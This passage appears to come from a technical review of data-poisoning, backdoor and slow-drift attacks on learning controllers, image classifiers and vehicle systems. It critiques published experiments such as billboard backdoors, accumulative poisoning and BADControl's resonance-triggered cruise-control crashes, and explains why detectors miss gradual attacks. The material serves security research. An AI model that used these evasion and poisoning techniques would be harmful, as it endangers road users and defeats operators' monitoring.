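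A more accurate prediction model did not help much either. Hopper's model had the smallest error of the four and the highest threshold. Hong also trained networks of three sizes for each robot. Going from the smallest to the largest cut HalfCheetah's prediction error from 0.254 to 0.145 but left the threshold essentially unchanged. Hong attributes this to the detectors measuring drift relative to normal scatter, which shrinks along with the error. But that would leave the threshold unchanged only if the better model also shrank the drift's own contribution. The threshold may simply have changed too little to notice. The error is squared, so cutting it by 43% should lower the detectable offset by only about a quarter, which is hard to see in a sweep covering a factor of 5,000.

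Detectors sometimes flag drift below the threshold. Walker2d's detectors gave false alarms in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no drift. After Hong corrected for this, the thresholds for different settings converged on about 0.002. The lowest threshold listed for Ant is also doubtful, because it is ε = 0.0001, the same value at which Hong measured false alarms.

The threshold also depends on how long the run lasts. An increase of 0.0003 per step is far too small to disturb HalfCheetah's predictions alone, so the alarm must come from the accumulated offset. With a fixed reference, a slower ramp reaches the same offset later, so the threshold would probably be about ten times lower in a run ten times as long. A detector with a moving reference may never detect a slow enough ramp, because the reference can follow it indefinitely.

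Hong also tried the cumulative-sum test, which in theory is well suited to detecting small, lasting shifts. Its false-alarm rate exceeded 95% without any drift, because the network's prediction errors rise and fall even when nothing is wrong. The formulas for false alarms and delay assume steady noise, so they did not hold here.

### Falling before the alarm

At ε = 0.05, several times its threshold, Hopper fell about 25 steps after the drift began, when the offset had reached only 1.25 and no detector had fired. At much higher intensities, the detectors fired before the fall. Hong attributes the missed detection to detectors needing about 50 steps of drifted data. This fits the detector with the 50-step window, but the percentile detector needs only five steps, so the residuals it monitored must have looked ordinary until shortly before the fall.

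Hopper fell in about half of the runs even with almost no drift, so the attack did not cause all of the falls. A drift that topples a robot in 25 steps is also too fast to count as slow poisoning. A slow attack on a learning controller could still give as little warning, because the one-state car's performance barely worsened until its estimate neared the point of instability.

### The claim about oscillating drift

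Hong reports that every detector missed the oscillating drift at every intensity, and concludes that the residuals contain no information about it. If that means a detection rate near zero, it is hard to reconcile with the frequent false alarms on Walker2d.

The larger problem is that the same ε produces disturbances of different sizes. Linear drift grows to 700ε by the end of a run, while the oscillation never exceeds ε. At ε = 0.01 on HalfCheetah, Hong found that linear drift raised the power of the prediction-error signal to about 200 times normal, whereas the oscillation left it at 0.8 times normal. But the linear offset had reached 7 by the end of the run, while the oscillating one had never passed 0.01, and no detector would have caught a linear drift that stopped at 0.01 either.

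The claim is better supported at the top of the range, where ε = 0.5 and the offset swings between −0.5 and 0.5. The most sensitive settings caught ramps on HalfCheetah that ended at about 0.2, and the oscillation is larger than that for about 36 of every 50 steps. Yet Hong's detectors, whose thresholds spanned a tenfold range, all missed it. For HalfCheetah and Ant, then, an offset that keeps reversing seems harder to detect than a lasting one of similar size. The test provides very little evidence for Hopper, because a ramp there set off an alarm only if it would have ended at an offset of several units.

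It is less clear why the detectors missed the oscillation. Hong argues that the positive and negative deviations cancel over each cycle. They would cancel in a plain average, but the detectors use squared residuals, which are positive for deviations in either direction. Perhaps a lasting offset pushes the robot into movements that were absent from the network's training data, while an offset that keeps reversing lets the robot recover. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. None of the detectors checked for a repeating pattern, so one that did might still catch the oscillation.

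Oscillation is a poor way to shift a learned parameter. Suppose the deceleration readings swing 1 m/s² either side of the truth, completing one cycle every 100 brakings. The braking estimator with γ = 0.01 then moves by only about 0.16 m/s² each way, and the average effect is zero. Rhythm matters more when the controller has a backdoor that the rhythm triggers, like the one Burbano and colleagues built.

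In Hong's experiment, the policy and the prediction network did not change after training, so drift that escaped the detectors misled the robot only while it lasted and did not alter what the robot had learned. The study therefore tests whether detectors miss drift, as a slow poisoner needs them to, but not whether that drift can corrupt what a controller learns, which is the poisoner's goal.

### High scores against other attacks

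Reported results for detectors in cars and their components are often much better, but usually against attacks of a different kind. In *Detecting stealthy cyberattacks on adaptive cruise control vehicles*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2023) simulated a ring road with both human-driven cars and cars on adaptive cruise control. They trained a neural network to generate normal sequences of speed, spacing and acceleration. Their detector flags a stretch of driving when the network cannot produce a close match for it.

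The detector caught every attacked stretch in nearly all of its tests, but its precision, the fraction of alarms that were real, was only 0.75 to 0.85. If the test contained equal numbers of attacked and normal stretches, which seems likely from the accuracy figures, the detector flagged 18% to 33% of the normal ones. With two-second stretches, that is a false alarm about every seven seconds of normal driving.

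"Stealthy" here means the attacks cause no collision. One adds random disturbances to the car's acceleration, another adds random errors to the measured gap and relative speed, and the third delays the measurements by a second. None of these attacks grows slowly. The detector examined at most 12 seconds of driving at a time, and a change that takes months looks constant over that time. The data would show a car that brakes a little more gently than most, as a heavily loaded one does. Because the detector's training data serve as a fixed reference, it might eventually flag the change, but the false alarms suggest that the change would have to be large.

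A gradual attack can still have noticeable effects. *Cybersecurity-Focused Anomaly Detection in Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (2025) describes another car-following simulation, in which a car's perceived gap to the vehicle ahead gradually shrinks. The car repeatedly speeds up and slows down, which a detector trained on normal driving could plausibly detect.

The highest detection scores come from tests on images. In *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025) poisoned the training pictures for a traffic-sign classifier with faint patterns, one for each type of sign. The classifier learned the patterns instead of the signs, and its accuracy on clean German signs fell from 99.90% to 10.6%. A small detection network then distinguished poisoned pictures from clean ones with 99.11% to 99.97% accuracy, depending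 on how strong the patterns were.

That network's task was easier than detecting slow drift. Hapuarachchi and colleagues poisoned half of its 39,209 training pictures with the same kind of pattern and labelled each picture as poisoned or clean. The network could also classify each picture on its own, because every poisoned picture contains the whole pattern. A deceleration reading of 6.01 m/s² instead of 6 has no such pattern. Cars that haven't been attacked produce that value every day, so a detector can find the poisoning only in the trend over many readings.

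An attacker who could add only a little false data at a time would also achieve almost nothing with this poisoning method. When Hapuarachchi and colleagues left just 5% of the training pictures clean, the classifier's accuracy recovered to over 90%. A detector's success against this method is therefore weak evidence that it would catch the methods such an attacker would choose.

### Drift in vehicle data

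Researchers have tested detectors on drifting vehicle signals since at least 2019, but the drifts have lasted only seconds. In *CANet*, Hanselmann, Dormann and colleagues (2019) defined a "continuous change" attack, in which a signal on the car's internal network moves slowly away from its true value. They included it in tests on data from a real vehicle, where a typical attack lasted two to four seconds.

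Wang, Masoud and Khojandi (2019), in *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors*, added "gradual drift" to speed and position data for a simulated car following a real speed recording. No drift lasted more than 20 readings, or two seconds. They scored detectors by the chance that a false reading looks more suspicious than a true one (guessing scores 0.5). With no communication delay, their best detector's score fell from 0.98 to 0.94 as the anomalies got smaller. The score of a simpler detector that ignored the car ahead fell from 0.91 to 0.73. These scores combine drift with sudden jumps, noise and constant offsets, and drift may have been easier or harder to detect than the others.

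*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari et al., 2025) reports results for drift separately. Longari and colleagues used more than two hours of network traffic from an Alfa Romeo Giulia and changed one signal gradually over 25 messages. Six detectors caught between 43% and 78% of the altered messages. The same detector designs caught 84% to 98% when the values were random, and 100% in a separate set of recordings where attackers had injected false engine-speed and gear messages into a moving car. Replacing messages with genuine ones recorded earlier was harder to detect than gradual change, and no detector caught more than 36% of the replacements.

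The best result against repeated small steps comes from work on GPS spoofing. In *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN*, Mohammadi, Ahmari and colleagues (2025) took real driving data from Honda and shifted the reported position 101 times, by 1.41 metres each time. Each step was below their basic alarm limit of 1.79 metres. A second check, which compares each error with the average and spread of past errors, detected the attack with a reported accuracy of 98.38%. The detector clearly worked, although the accuracy figure cannot be quite right, because it should fall between the share of normal readings passed (99.18%) and the share of attacks caught (100%).

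The steps were still large. At ten displacement readings a second, the false position moves more than 140 metres in about ten seconds. An attack a hundred times slower would cover the same distance in about 17 minutes, with steps of 1.4 centimetres, but Mohammadi and colleagues did not test an attack that slow. Their detector also updates its average with every reading it accepts, starting from 120,000 clean ones. By Kloft and Laskov's formulas, an attacker would need between 100,000 and 200,000 false readings, or three to six hours of driving, to move that average by one alarm width.

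In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (November 2026), ud din and Ahmed tested the same detectors against gradual and abrupt falsification of readings. They simulated a lane-keeping car and set each detector to flag 1% of normal readings. Five learned detectors, including CANet, flagged between 1.6% and 2.4% of readings while a gradually applied offset took the car out of its lane. The same five flagged at least 98% of readings when the false values were random, and between 61% and 79% when the attacker froze the signal or replayed old data.

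A chi-squared test did even worse, flagging 0.3% of readings under the gradual attack, which is below its normal false-alarm rate. The car's position estimate had followed the false readings, so the residual stayed small, much as it does with a moving reference. This was sensor spoofing, not poisoning, because the attack lasted less than ten seconds and the controller's parameters never changed. If a controller had been updating its parameters from the same readings, none of these detectors would have signaled that it should stop updating.

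## Experiments that poison a system while it is still learning

Researchers have attacked some systems that were still learning, unlike Hong's robots and the lane-keeping car that ud din and Ahmed attacked. Most of these systems were image classifiers. One group called its attack "slow poisoning", but its target was a traffic signal that does not learn.

### Billboards beside the traffic lights

A neural network that recognises traffic lights in one town may do badly in another where the lights look different. In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) reproduced this problem in the driving simulator CARLA. Their network classified 99.57% of test images correctly in the town where it was trained, but only 65.51% in a second town with 37 lights. Retraining on images from the second town raised its accuracy there to 98.25%.

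The attacker puts electronic billboards next to some of the second town's traffic lights. While the car collects images for retraining, each billboard shows a dog when the light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. After retraining, the attacker changes the pairings so that a cat appears with green, a fish with red and a dog with yellow.

| Lights with billboards during retraining | Share of the town's lights | Accuracy at those lights | Accuracy at all lights |
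|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 77% | 85% |
| 5 | 14% | 69% | 75% |
| 9 | 24% | 64% | 73% |
| 18 | 49% | 62% | 63% |
| 37 | 100% | 34% | 34% |

After retraining on clean images, the network scored 98.25% on test images that included billboards, so the billboards did not simply distract it. After retraining on poisoned images, it misread even lights that had no billboard during retraining, once the attacker put one there.

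Accuracy at the poisoned lights barely changed when their number rose from 9 to 18, but it fell to about a third when the attacker poisoned all 37. This is probably because the network has to keep using the lamp as long as some lights have no billboard. Even with all 37 poisoned, the network did not rely only on the billboards, or it would have got every image wrong.

That network would have mistaken green lights for red, red for yellow and yellow for green, but never red for green, which is the most dangerous mistake. Patel and colleagues report overall accuracy but not which mistakes occurred.

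An auditor who checked every record would find nothing to delete, because every label is correct. A person who sees a red light beside a picture of a cat writes "red", which does not indicate which part of the image the network should use to reach that answer. The false pattern lies in the timing of the billboards across many records. Test images from the same drives would probably not reveal it either, because the cat would still appear with red, but covering the billboards or shuffling their pictures would reveal it.

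Retraining less of the network helped somewhat. With 18 poisoned lights, accuracy at those lights was 74% when the software adjusted only about a fifth of the parameters and 62% when it adjusted all of them.

The billboards followed the false pattern throughout data collection, roughly ten minutes of footage at 60 images a second, so the attack was not gradual. It is a backdoor in the perception layer, because the attacker has to control the billboards again later. The vehicle's control gains never change.

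### Preparing a model for one damaging update

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, spread an attack over many updates. Their attacker keeps accuracy nearly constant while making the model fragile, then breaks it with a single batch of data. They observed that trying to do as much damage as possible at each update instead causes accuracy to decline steadily, which gives an operator time to stop the learning.

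To see how this works, let L_val be the model's error on ordinary test images and L_T its error on the batch that arrives at step T. The learner changes its parameters θ in the direction that reduces L_T, at a rate β. To a first approximation, its error on ordinary images becomes

$$L_{val}(\theta_{T+1}) \approx L_{val}(\theta_T) - \beta\,\nabla L_{val}(\theta_T)\cdot\nabla L_T(\theta_T)$$

In a healthy model, the two gradients point roughly the same way. Their product is positive, and learning from the batch reduces the error on other images too. The attacker makes the product strongly negative, so that learning from the same batch does harm. To do this, the attacker steers each earlier update towards

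$$\nabla L_t + \lambda\,\nabla_\theta\left(\nabla L_{val}\cdot\nabla L_T\right)$$

The first term is ordinary learning, which keeps accuracy up. The second lowers the product, and λ sets how fast.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten categories such as cats and lorries. The model learned from clean data for 20,000 updates, and the attacker then interfered with the next 1,000. Accuracy was 82.09% after this preparation and fell to 27.66% after one more update, on a clean batch. When the attacker skipped the preparation and poisoned only one batch, accuracy fell from 83.38% to 72.07%.

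The damage grew with the number of preparatory updates. In a related set of runs, accuracy after the final clean batch was 84% with 50 updates, 63% with 200 and 42% with 500. An operator who watched only accuracy would have had little warning in any of these runs.

These figures come from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices compute changes to a shared model and send them to a server. The attacker altered those changes directly. The effect was much weaker when the attacker could only make hard-to-see changes to training images. The largest drop in the main comparison was from 81.34% to 69.35%, compared with about three points without preparation. Altering only one image in ten during the preparation still produced a drop of about six points.

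In both settings the attacker needs the model's current parameters, the means to compute its gradients, and the contents of the final batch in advance. Someone who can read all this from a car has probably already broken into its computer. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) considers a more limited attacker, who targets models that adapt while in use. This attacker has access to the original model and some of the incoming data but cannot see the model as it changes.

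The braking estimator from earlier sections can't be made fragile like this, because each reading moves b̂ by the same fraction γ of the gap, whatever came before. A least-squares estimator that gradually forgets old data can be. It moves by u²/V of the gap, where u is the size of the command and

$$V_k = 0.99\,V_{k-1} + u_k^2$$

With commands of size 1, V settles at 100 and each reading moves the estimate by 1% of the gap. After 500 gentle commands of size 0.1, V has fallen to about 1.65, and the next command of size 1 moves the estimate by 38% of the gap. A lead driver who kept the traffic unusually smooth could produce this state without falsifying anything. A single deceleration reading 10% too high would then raise the braking estimate by nearly 4%, compared with 0.1% when V is 100.

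### Slow poisoning of a traffic signal

*An Innovative Attack Modelling and Attack Detection Approach* (Dasgupta, Hollis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on a simulated traffic signal that receives radio messages from approaching cars. The signal calculates the average waiting time per approaching vehicle for each of eight movements, such as eastbound traffic going straight on. The movement with the highest average gets the green light, and the signal repeats the calculation every five seconds.

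An attacker near the junction broadcasts messages that pretend to come from moving cars. A moving car has a waiting time of zero, so each fake one lowers the average waiting time. If six real cars have each waited 30 seconds, six fake ones reduce the average from 30 seconds to 15, and a side road whose drivers have waited 20 seconds then gets the green light first.

The fake cars obey traffic rules, keep safe distances and arrive gradually enough to avoid a jump in the vehicle count. Dasgupta and colleagues found a suitable arrival rate by trial and error. They started the attack 400 seconds into a 2,400-second run, and a queue built up on the eastbound approach until about 1,000 seconds. The queue then shrank because the signal gave the real cars more green time as their waits grew. The vehicle count rose above normal in five later periods. The study does not quantify the extra delay to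 drivers.

The baseline detector was a neural network that predicted the number of vehicles on the approach from recent counts and waiting times. It raised an alarm if a prediction was wrong by more than three vehicles, its largest error on clean data. The predictions followed the poisoned counts closely, much as a moving reference would, and the detector first raised an alarm at about 1,750 seconds, more than 22 minutes into the attack.

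A second detector also used vehicle counts and waiting times from the previous junction. That data was clean because the fake cars first appeared between the two junctions, and the detector flagged the attack when the vehicle count rose. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one attack in one traffic pattern, with no reported false alarm rate. An attacker who could also send consistent fake traffic through the previous junction would remove the detector's advantage.

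The signal did not learn from the false data. Like adaptive cruise control, it adapts by applying a fixed rule to new measurements. When the fake messages stop, the averages are correct again, although the real queue takes time to clear. In this report's terms, the attack is slow sensor spoofing. The study provides evidence about detecting slow changes, but not about corrupting what a controller has learned.

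A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning based Cyberattack Model for Adaptive Traffic Signal Controller* (Irfan, Rahman and colleagues, 2022), automated the choice of rate by training a program to inject fake cars wherever they would cause the most waiting. Congestion levelled off after about 11,000 simulation steps. As in the earlier work, the signal itself did not learn. The paper describes the attack as gradual, yet the program settled on about 1,000 fake cars per 1,000 steps, and the study did not test whether a detector would catch the attack.

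A fake car exists only as radio messages, but the simulator treats it as a solid object, so real cars queue behind it. Irfan and colleagues also corrected this flaw, by deleting fake cars that braked harder than about 1 m/s², and described this as the first such correction. The queue in the 2021 study may therefore be partly an artefact of the simulation.

### One poisoned task in a sequence

Recent work has moved to continual learning, in which a model learns a sequence of tasks. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can only alter the images in one task and cannot see the model, the earlier tasks or the later ones.

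The attacker applies a standard distortion, such as blur, to half of the categories in the task and leaves the labels correct. The model can then tell the categories apart by the distortion instead of what the images show, which is the same kind of shortcut as the billboards. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two categories each, with the third task poisoned. In joint training, the model learns from all the data together. The sequential learner uses a common method called Learning without Forgetting, which stores no old images.

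| Training | Earlier categories | Poisoned task | Later categories | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, clean | 93.4% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| Joint, poisoned | 93.8% | 46.2% | 92.7% | 83.8% |
| Sequential, clean | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| Sequential, poisoned | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

Joint training confined the damage to the poisoned categories, but in sequential training it spread to categories the attacker had not poisoned, including ones the model had not yet been trained on. Hu and Duan's guarantee for a small number of poisoned tasks does not apply here, since it assumes that the model learns the same thing from every task.

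Elastic weight consolidation, a different sequential method, lost only 3.4 points overall on the same test, though it started at just 18.2%. Methods that mix stored old images with new ones also resisted poisoning better, because the stored images were clean.

Pawlak and colleagues found that the attacker had to distort nearly every image in the chosen categories. In a larger test with 100 categories, distorting every image in half of one task's categories altered 5% of all the training data. Distorting only 80% of those images, or 4% of all the data, was much less effective. This suggests that spreading the distortion thinly would probably weaken the attack, although they did not test distorting a few images in every task.

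An operator could still miss the concentrated version. Engineers often set aside part of each new batch to check the model, but here that part contained the same distortions, so the model scored reasonably well on it and much worse on clean images.

### Poison that blocks later learning

An attacker might also want a system to fail at something it has yet to learn. Kluss and Bunzel (2026) call poison that does this a "learning blocker" in *Catastrophic Learning*. They tested six attacks in 4,480 runs, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The models learned one category at a time, using three methods of continual learning.

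In the simplest attack, the attacker labels one category as another that the model will learn later. For example, the model might learn that pictures of a 2 are 9s before it sees a real 9. This reduced accuracy on the later category by up to 62 percentage points on MNIST and up to 40 on CIFAR-10. Anyone who compared the images with their labels would notice the errors, because the attack mislabels the entire category.

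Four other attacks used image changes that are hard to see. When the attacker altered images of the target category itself, accuracy on that category usually fell to nearly zero. Altering an earlier category to block a later one was much less reliable. In one version, with one of the learning methods, accuracy on the later category improved in five of eight cases. The delayed attack that is hardest to notice was therefore the weakest, and it required access to a copy of the model.

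A learning blocker would make a braking controller slow to detect a real change, such as worn pads. None of these experiments closely resembles that case, because their models learn new categories rather than revise a number they have already learned.

Damage done during one task can also persist through later clean training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) describes an attacker who controls the training process for a single task and hides a backdoor in the parts of the network that change least. This attack requires control of the training software, which false sensor readings cannot provide.

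### Choosing which true records to reuse

Many continual learners store some old examples and replay them alongside new data to keep the model from forgetting. In *Amnesia*, Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026) studied an insider who controls only which stored examples the learner replays. The insider changes no image, label or model parameter.

The company is assumed to check that the number of replayed examples stays fixed and that each category keeps roughly its normal share. Within those limits, the insider favours categories on which the model has recently made large errors. If p₀(c) is the normal share of category c and u_c its recent error, the new share is

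$$p(c) = \frac{p_0(c)\,e^{\alpha u_c}}{\sum_j p_0(j)\,e^{\alpha u_j}}$$

where the insider chooses the largest α that the check allows. Favouring some categories means rehearsing others less, and the model forgets those.

Poisoning cut the accuracy of a standard replay method on CIFAR-10 from 50.4% to 29.3%. Three more elaborate methods lost 28 to 31 percentage points. A version of the attack that measured the permitted deviation differently usually did more damage but was easier to detect.

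The reported deviations are surprisingly small given how much harm the attack did. With the standard method, 95% of the replay batches used at most a twentieth of the permitted deviation. By a standard inequality, those batches moved no more than about 5% of the replayed examples between categories, or two or three images in a batch of 50. The insider also chose which images to replay within each category, favouring those with large errors, and the company's checks did not cover that choice. This selection may account for much of the damage, but the published comparison does not separate its effect from that of changing the mix of categories.

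A vehicle maker's retraining software could have the same weakness. Someone who controlled the selection of old driving records could leave out most records of braking with a full load, and the next model would handle that kind of braking worse. Every record would be genuine, so a search for falsified data would find nothing. Checking the number of records from each load range would catch this omission, but not a biased selection within each range.

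### Two steps towards driving

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) studies a network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. The network first learned from five driving videos, and its last layers then adapted to a sixth with difficult lighting, where some labels might be false. The method calculates an upper limit on the network's error that holds for every permitted set of false labels, rather than attacking the network. This limit rose as the number of possibly poisoned labels grew. The error is measured on recorded video, where a wrong angle does not change what the camera sees next.

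Attackers can damage a shared driving model in ways that short tests miss. *Poster: FedWM-Guard* (2026) considers cars that jointly train a "world model", which predicts how traffic will develop, by sending updates to a server. Compromised cars coordinate over several rounds to keep next-step predictions accurate while corrupting forecasts many steps ahead. For example, if a model overestimates a gap by 1% at each step and the errors compound, the predicted gap is 64% too large after 50 steps. The attackers can also time their updates to resemble late updates from honest cars, which differ from the current model anyway.

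### How close the experiments come to a vehicle

| Study | Duration of the attack | What the attacker can reach | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | All of one data collection | Billboards near the lights, before and after retraining | Reads traffic lights |
| Pang and colleagues | 1,000 updates | Model parameters, future data, and updates or images | Classifies small images |
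| Dasgupta and colleagues | About 33 minutes | Radio messages to the signal | Sets green lights, without learning |
| Pawlak and colleagues | One task of five or six | Images in that task | Classifies small images |
| Kluss and Bunzel | One task of ten | Data in one task, and in some attacks the model | Classifies small images |
| Sharshar and colleagues | Throughout replay | Software that selects old examples | Classifies small images |

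The attack by Pang and colleagues unfolds most like gradual poisoning. A car that brakes 100 times a day and learns from each braking would take ten days to make 1,000 updates. But their attacker works from inside the learning system. The attackers with only outside access used less subtle methods, such as a billboard that always follows the light or a distortion of nearly every image in a category. No experiment in the table combines small steps, access to sensor data alone and a vehicle controller that keeps learning.

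The image classifiers also lack the feedback that the traffic signal had, since a wrong answer does not change the next picture. Holding back the eastbound cars raised their average wait, which eventually led the signal to give them more green time, so the attacker had to keep counteracting that response.

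## Experiments with poisoned cruise control and lane keeping

Burbano and colleagues presented BADControl at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. Unlike the attacks on traffic lights and image classifiers, it changes the vehicle's control gains. The attacker alters some of the driving records that engineers use to tune a cruise or lane-keeping controller. The car then drives acceptably until something outside it, such as the traffic ahead, moves in a particular rhythm.

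### A weakness at one rhythm

A feedback loop amplifies oscillating inputs more at some frequencies than at others, much as small pushes on a playground swing build up mainly when they are in time with it. The loop's frequency response describes how strongly it amplifies an input at each frequency. Tuning the loop can raise its amplification at one frequency while barely changing it at others.

Take a cruise controller that sets the car's acceleration a from two measurements:

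$$a = 0.25\,e + k_v\,w$$

Here e is the actual gap minus the target gap, in metres, and w is the speed of the car ahead minus the car's own speed. The gain k_v damps the response. In steady traffic both e and w are zero, so a car with a badly wrong k_v follows exactly as it would with the right one. The table shows what happens when the car ahead changes speed. In the rhythm case, the lead car's speed rises and falls by 2 m/s around its average every 12.6 seconds.

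| Gain k_v | Gap lost after one sudden slowdown of 5 m/s | Gap lost when the rhythm has built up | Amplification of the speed swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 m | 2 m | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 m | 4 m | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 7.6 m | 10 m | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 8.6 m | 20 m | 5.1 |

With a target gap of 15 metres, the car with k_v = 0.1 gets through the sudden slowdown with more than 6 metres to spare. But it crashes within about half a minute when the car ahead speeds up and slows down rhythmically, even though that car never accelerates or brakes harder than 1 m/s².

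The flaw is partly visible in ordinary driving. After the single slowdown, the gap in the badly damped car keeps oscillating, with each cycle about half the size of the one before. A test driver who braked once and watched the gap for a minute would see it. A controller with more gains may give an attacker more ways to disguise the flaw, but a sharp resonance generally takes a long time to die out.

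### The objective and its constraints

Burbano and colleagues considered other goals for the attacker and rejected them. Maximising the car's tracking error would produce a controller so poor that nobody would use it. An unstable controller, the aim in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, would probably fail its first test drive. A peak in the frequency response does little until an outside signal excites it. The attacker therefore looks for the alterations Δ that solve

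$$\max_{\Delta}\;\max_{\omega}\;\left|G_K(e^{j\omega})\right|$$

where K is the controller that the tuning method computes from the altered records and |G_K| is the closed loop's amplification at frequency ω. Control engineers call the inner maximum the H-infinity norm, and they normally use it to make controllers more robust. The alterations must satisfy three constraints:

- No entry in the records changes by more than a set amount ε.
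- The closed loop stays stable, with a spectral radius below 1.
- The attacker alters only a chosen share ν of the entries.

The stability constraint is weak. If the example controller updates ten times a second, its spectral radius is about 0.95 with k_v = 1 and 0.995 with k_v = 0.1, so both gains satisfy the constraint. No constraint requires the poisoned controller to drive like the clean one. Burbano and colleagues designed the attack to leave normal driving intact, but the tests have to check whether it does.

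Small alterations can be enough because the tuning method adds up the influence of many records. A thousand equal errors that all push a gain the same way add up to a thousand times one error, while random errors of that size largely cancel and leave a total of about 32 times one error.

Burbano and colleagues measured how the peak amplification of a lane-keeping LQR depends on the share of data changed and the size of the changes. The clean controller's peak amplification was 1.

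| Largest change, relative to the largest value in the data | 10% of entries altered | 50% altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 1.1 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.1% | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

If the largest value in the data were one metre of drift from the lane centre, a change of 0.1% of that would be a millimetre, much smaller than a camera's ordinary errors. Real recordings contain such errors, but none of the reported experiments varies the noise in the tuning data, so it's unclear how well such small changes would work on data from a real road. The paper also gives this controller's peak as 2.5 in the appendix but 1.9 in the main text.

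### Crashes in simulation

The cruise-control tests used CARLA, the driving simulator from the billboard experiment. The attacker drives in front, followed by an ordinary car with a clean cruise controller and then the victim. The middle car copies the attacker's changes of speed, which passes the pattern on to the victim. An attack succeeds if the victim hits the middle car, so the attacker isn't involved in the crash.

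Burbano and colleagues tested speeds of 72, 88 and 104 km/h and target gaps of 15 and 20 metres.

| Victim's controller | Attacker's peak acceleration 0.5–3 m/s² | Attacker's peak acceleration 3.5–5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned PID | 33% crashed | 100% crashed |
| Poisoned LQR | 78% crashed | 100% crashed |
| Clean PID or LQR | None crashed | None crashed |

The percentages for gentler manoeuvres would fit 12 and 28 crashes out of 36 runs, if the acceleration rose in steps of 0.5 m/s².

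In one run with the poisoned LQR, the cars were travelling at 72 km/h, 15 metres apart. The victim kept braking after the cars ahead had begun to speed up. It then accelerated to 100 km/h as they slowed again, and hit the middle car about 12 seconds after the attack began, at a speed difference of 19 km/h. The delay in the victim's response matters as much as the strength of the response, because the gap closes fastest when one car speeds up while the other slows down.

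The attacker doesn't need to drive precisely. Burbano and colleagues added random noise to the attacker's commands in the harder manoeuvres. At a noise setting of 0.6, the number of crashes stayed the same, and at 1 the attacker still caused 60% of them. The successful manoeuvres had most of their strength at the trigger frequency.

The clean controllers' perfect record is good evidence that the poisoning caused these crashes, but weaker evidence that a clean cruise controller is safe from a hostile driver. In *D4+*, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) also used CARLA, searching for manoeuvres by an attacker's car that would make the unpoisoned cars behind it crash into each other. They found thousands, mostly at target gaps of 5 to 9 metres. Their cruise controllers were much harder to crash at gaps above about 11 metres, and the shortest gap tested in BADControl was 15 metres.

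Those gaps are still short for the speeds involved. At 104 km/h a car covers 15 metres in about half a second, while driving instructors usually recommend a two-second gap. A cruise controller that kept a longer gap at higher speeds would give the victim more room to recover, although a strong enough resonance could use up that room too.

### Lane keeping

The lane-keeping attack uses patches on the road to make the car misjudge the lane centre, first to one side and then to the other. When the car drives past evenly spaced patches at constant speed, the errors recur at regular intervals. Burbano and colleagues describe these errors as a sine wave added to the measured position.

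The test used a wave chosen to make a car with a clean controller just touch the lane line. Under the same wave, the car with the poisoned PID controller crossed the line by 62% of its own width, and the car with the poisoned LQR controller crossed it by 43%.

The clean car's score of 0% therefore depends on how the wave was chosen, as a slightly stronger wave would have pushed that car over the line too. It is fairer to compare how far each car strayed. The simulated lane was 3.6 metres wide and the car 2.09 metres, so the clean car touched the line when it was 0.76 metres off centre. The poisoned PID strayed about 2.05 metres and the poisoned LQR about 1.65, which is 2.7 and 2.2 times as far. That is enough to put much of the car in the next lane, but false readings also moved the clean car by three quarters of a metre.

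### Tests on small robots

Burbano and colleagues also tried the cruise-control attack on small robotic cars in their laboratory. One robot led and the other followed, using lidar to measure the gap. There was no car in between, so a successful attack made the victim run into the attacker. The robots travelled at 1 m/s with target gaps of 0.7 to 1.5 metres.

| Largest change in the lead robot's speed | Crashes with the flawed controller | Crashes with the clean controller |
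|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 50% | 0% |
| 0.50 m/s | 100% | 0% |
| 0.75 m/s | 100% | 0% |

They ran each attack three times. If that means three runs at each of the four gaps, every percentage comes from only 12 runs. The manoeuvres were also large relative to the robot's speed. A change of 0.5 m/s is half its normal speed, proportionally the same as a car on a motorway going from 100 km/h to 50 or 150.

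For this test, the experimenters drove the robot at various speeds, fitted a model to its motion, used the model to compute a flawed controller and installed that controller in the victim. The result shows that a flaw designed on a model can survive the friction, delays and sensor noise of a real machine. It is weak evidence on whether an attacker could have introduced the flaw through a manufacturer's data, since nobody had to get altered records past an engineer.

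### A search that missed the flaw

To find out whether testing would expose the backdoor, Burbano and colleagues used Acero, a program that controls one car in a simulator and looks for ways to make another car crash. They tested each poisoned controller in 30 runs totaling more than 15 hours. Acero found no crash with the LQR and one with the PID.

Acero is a capable tool. Song, Ozmen and colleagues, in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, used it to find 219 attacks on openpilot and 122 on Autoware, two open-source driving systems. It is guided by the time to collision, which for the two cars behind the attacker is

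$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{\text{gap between the cars}}{\text{speed at which the gap is closing}}$$

At each moment, the program simulates the next step for several throttle and brake commands and keeps the command that lowers this time most. It then repeats the process from the new position.

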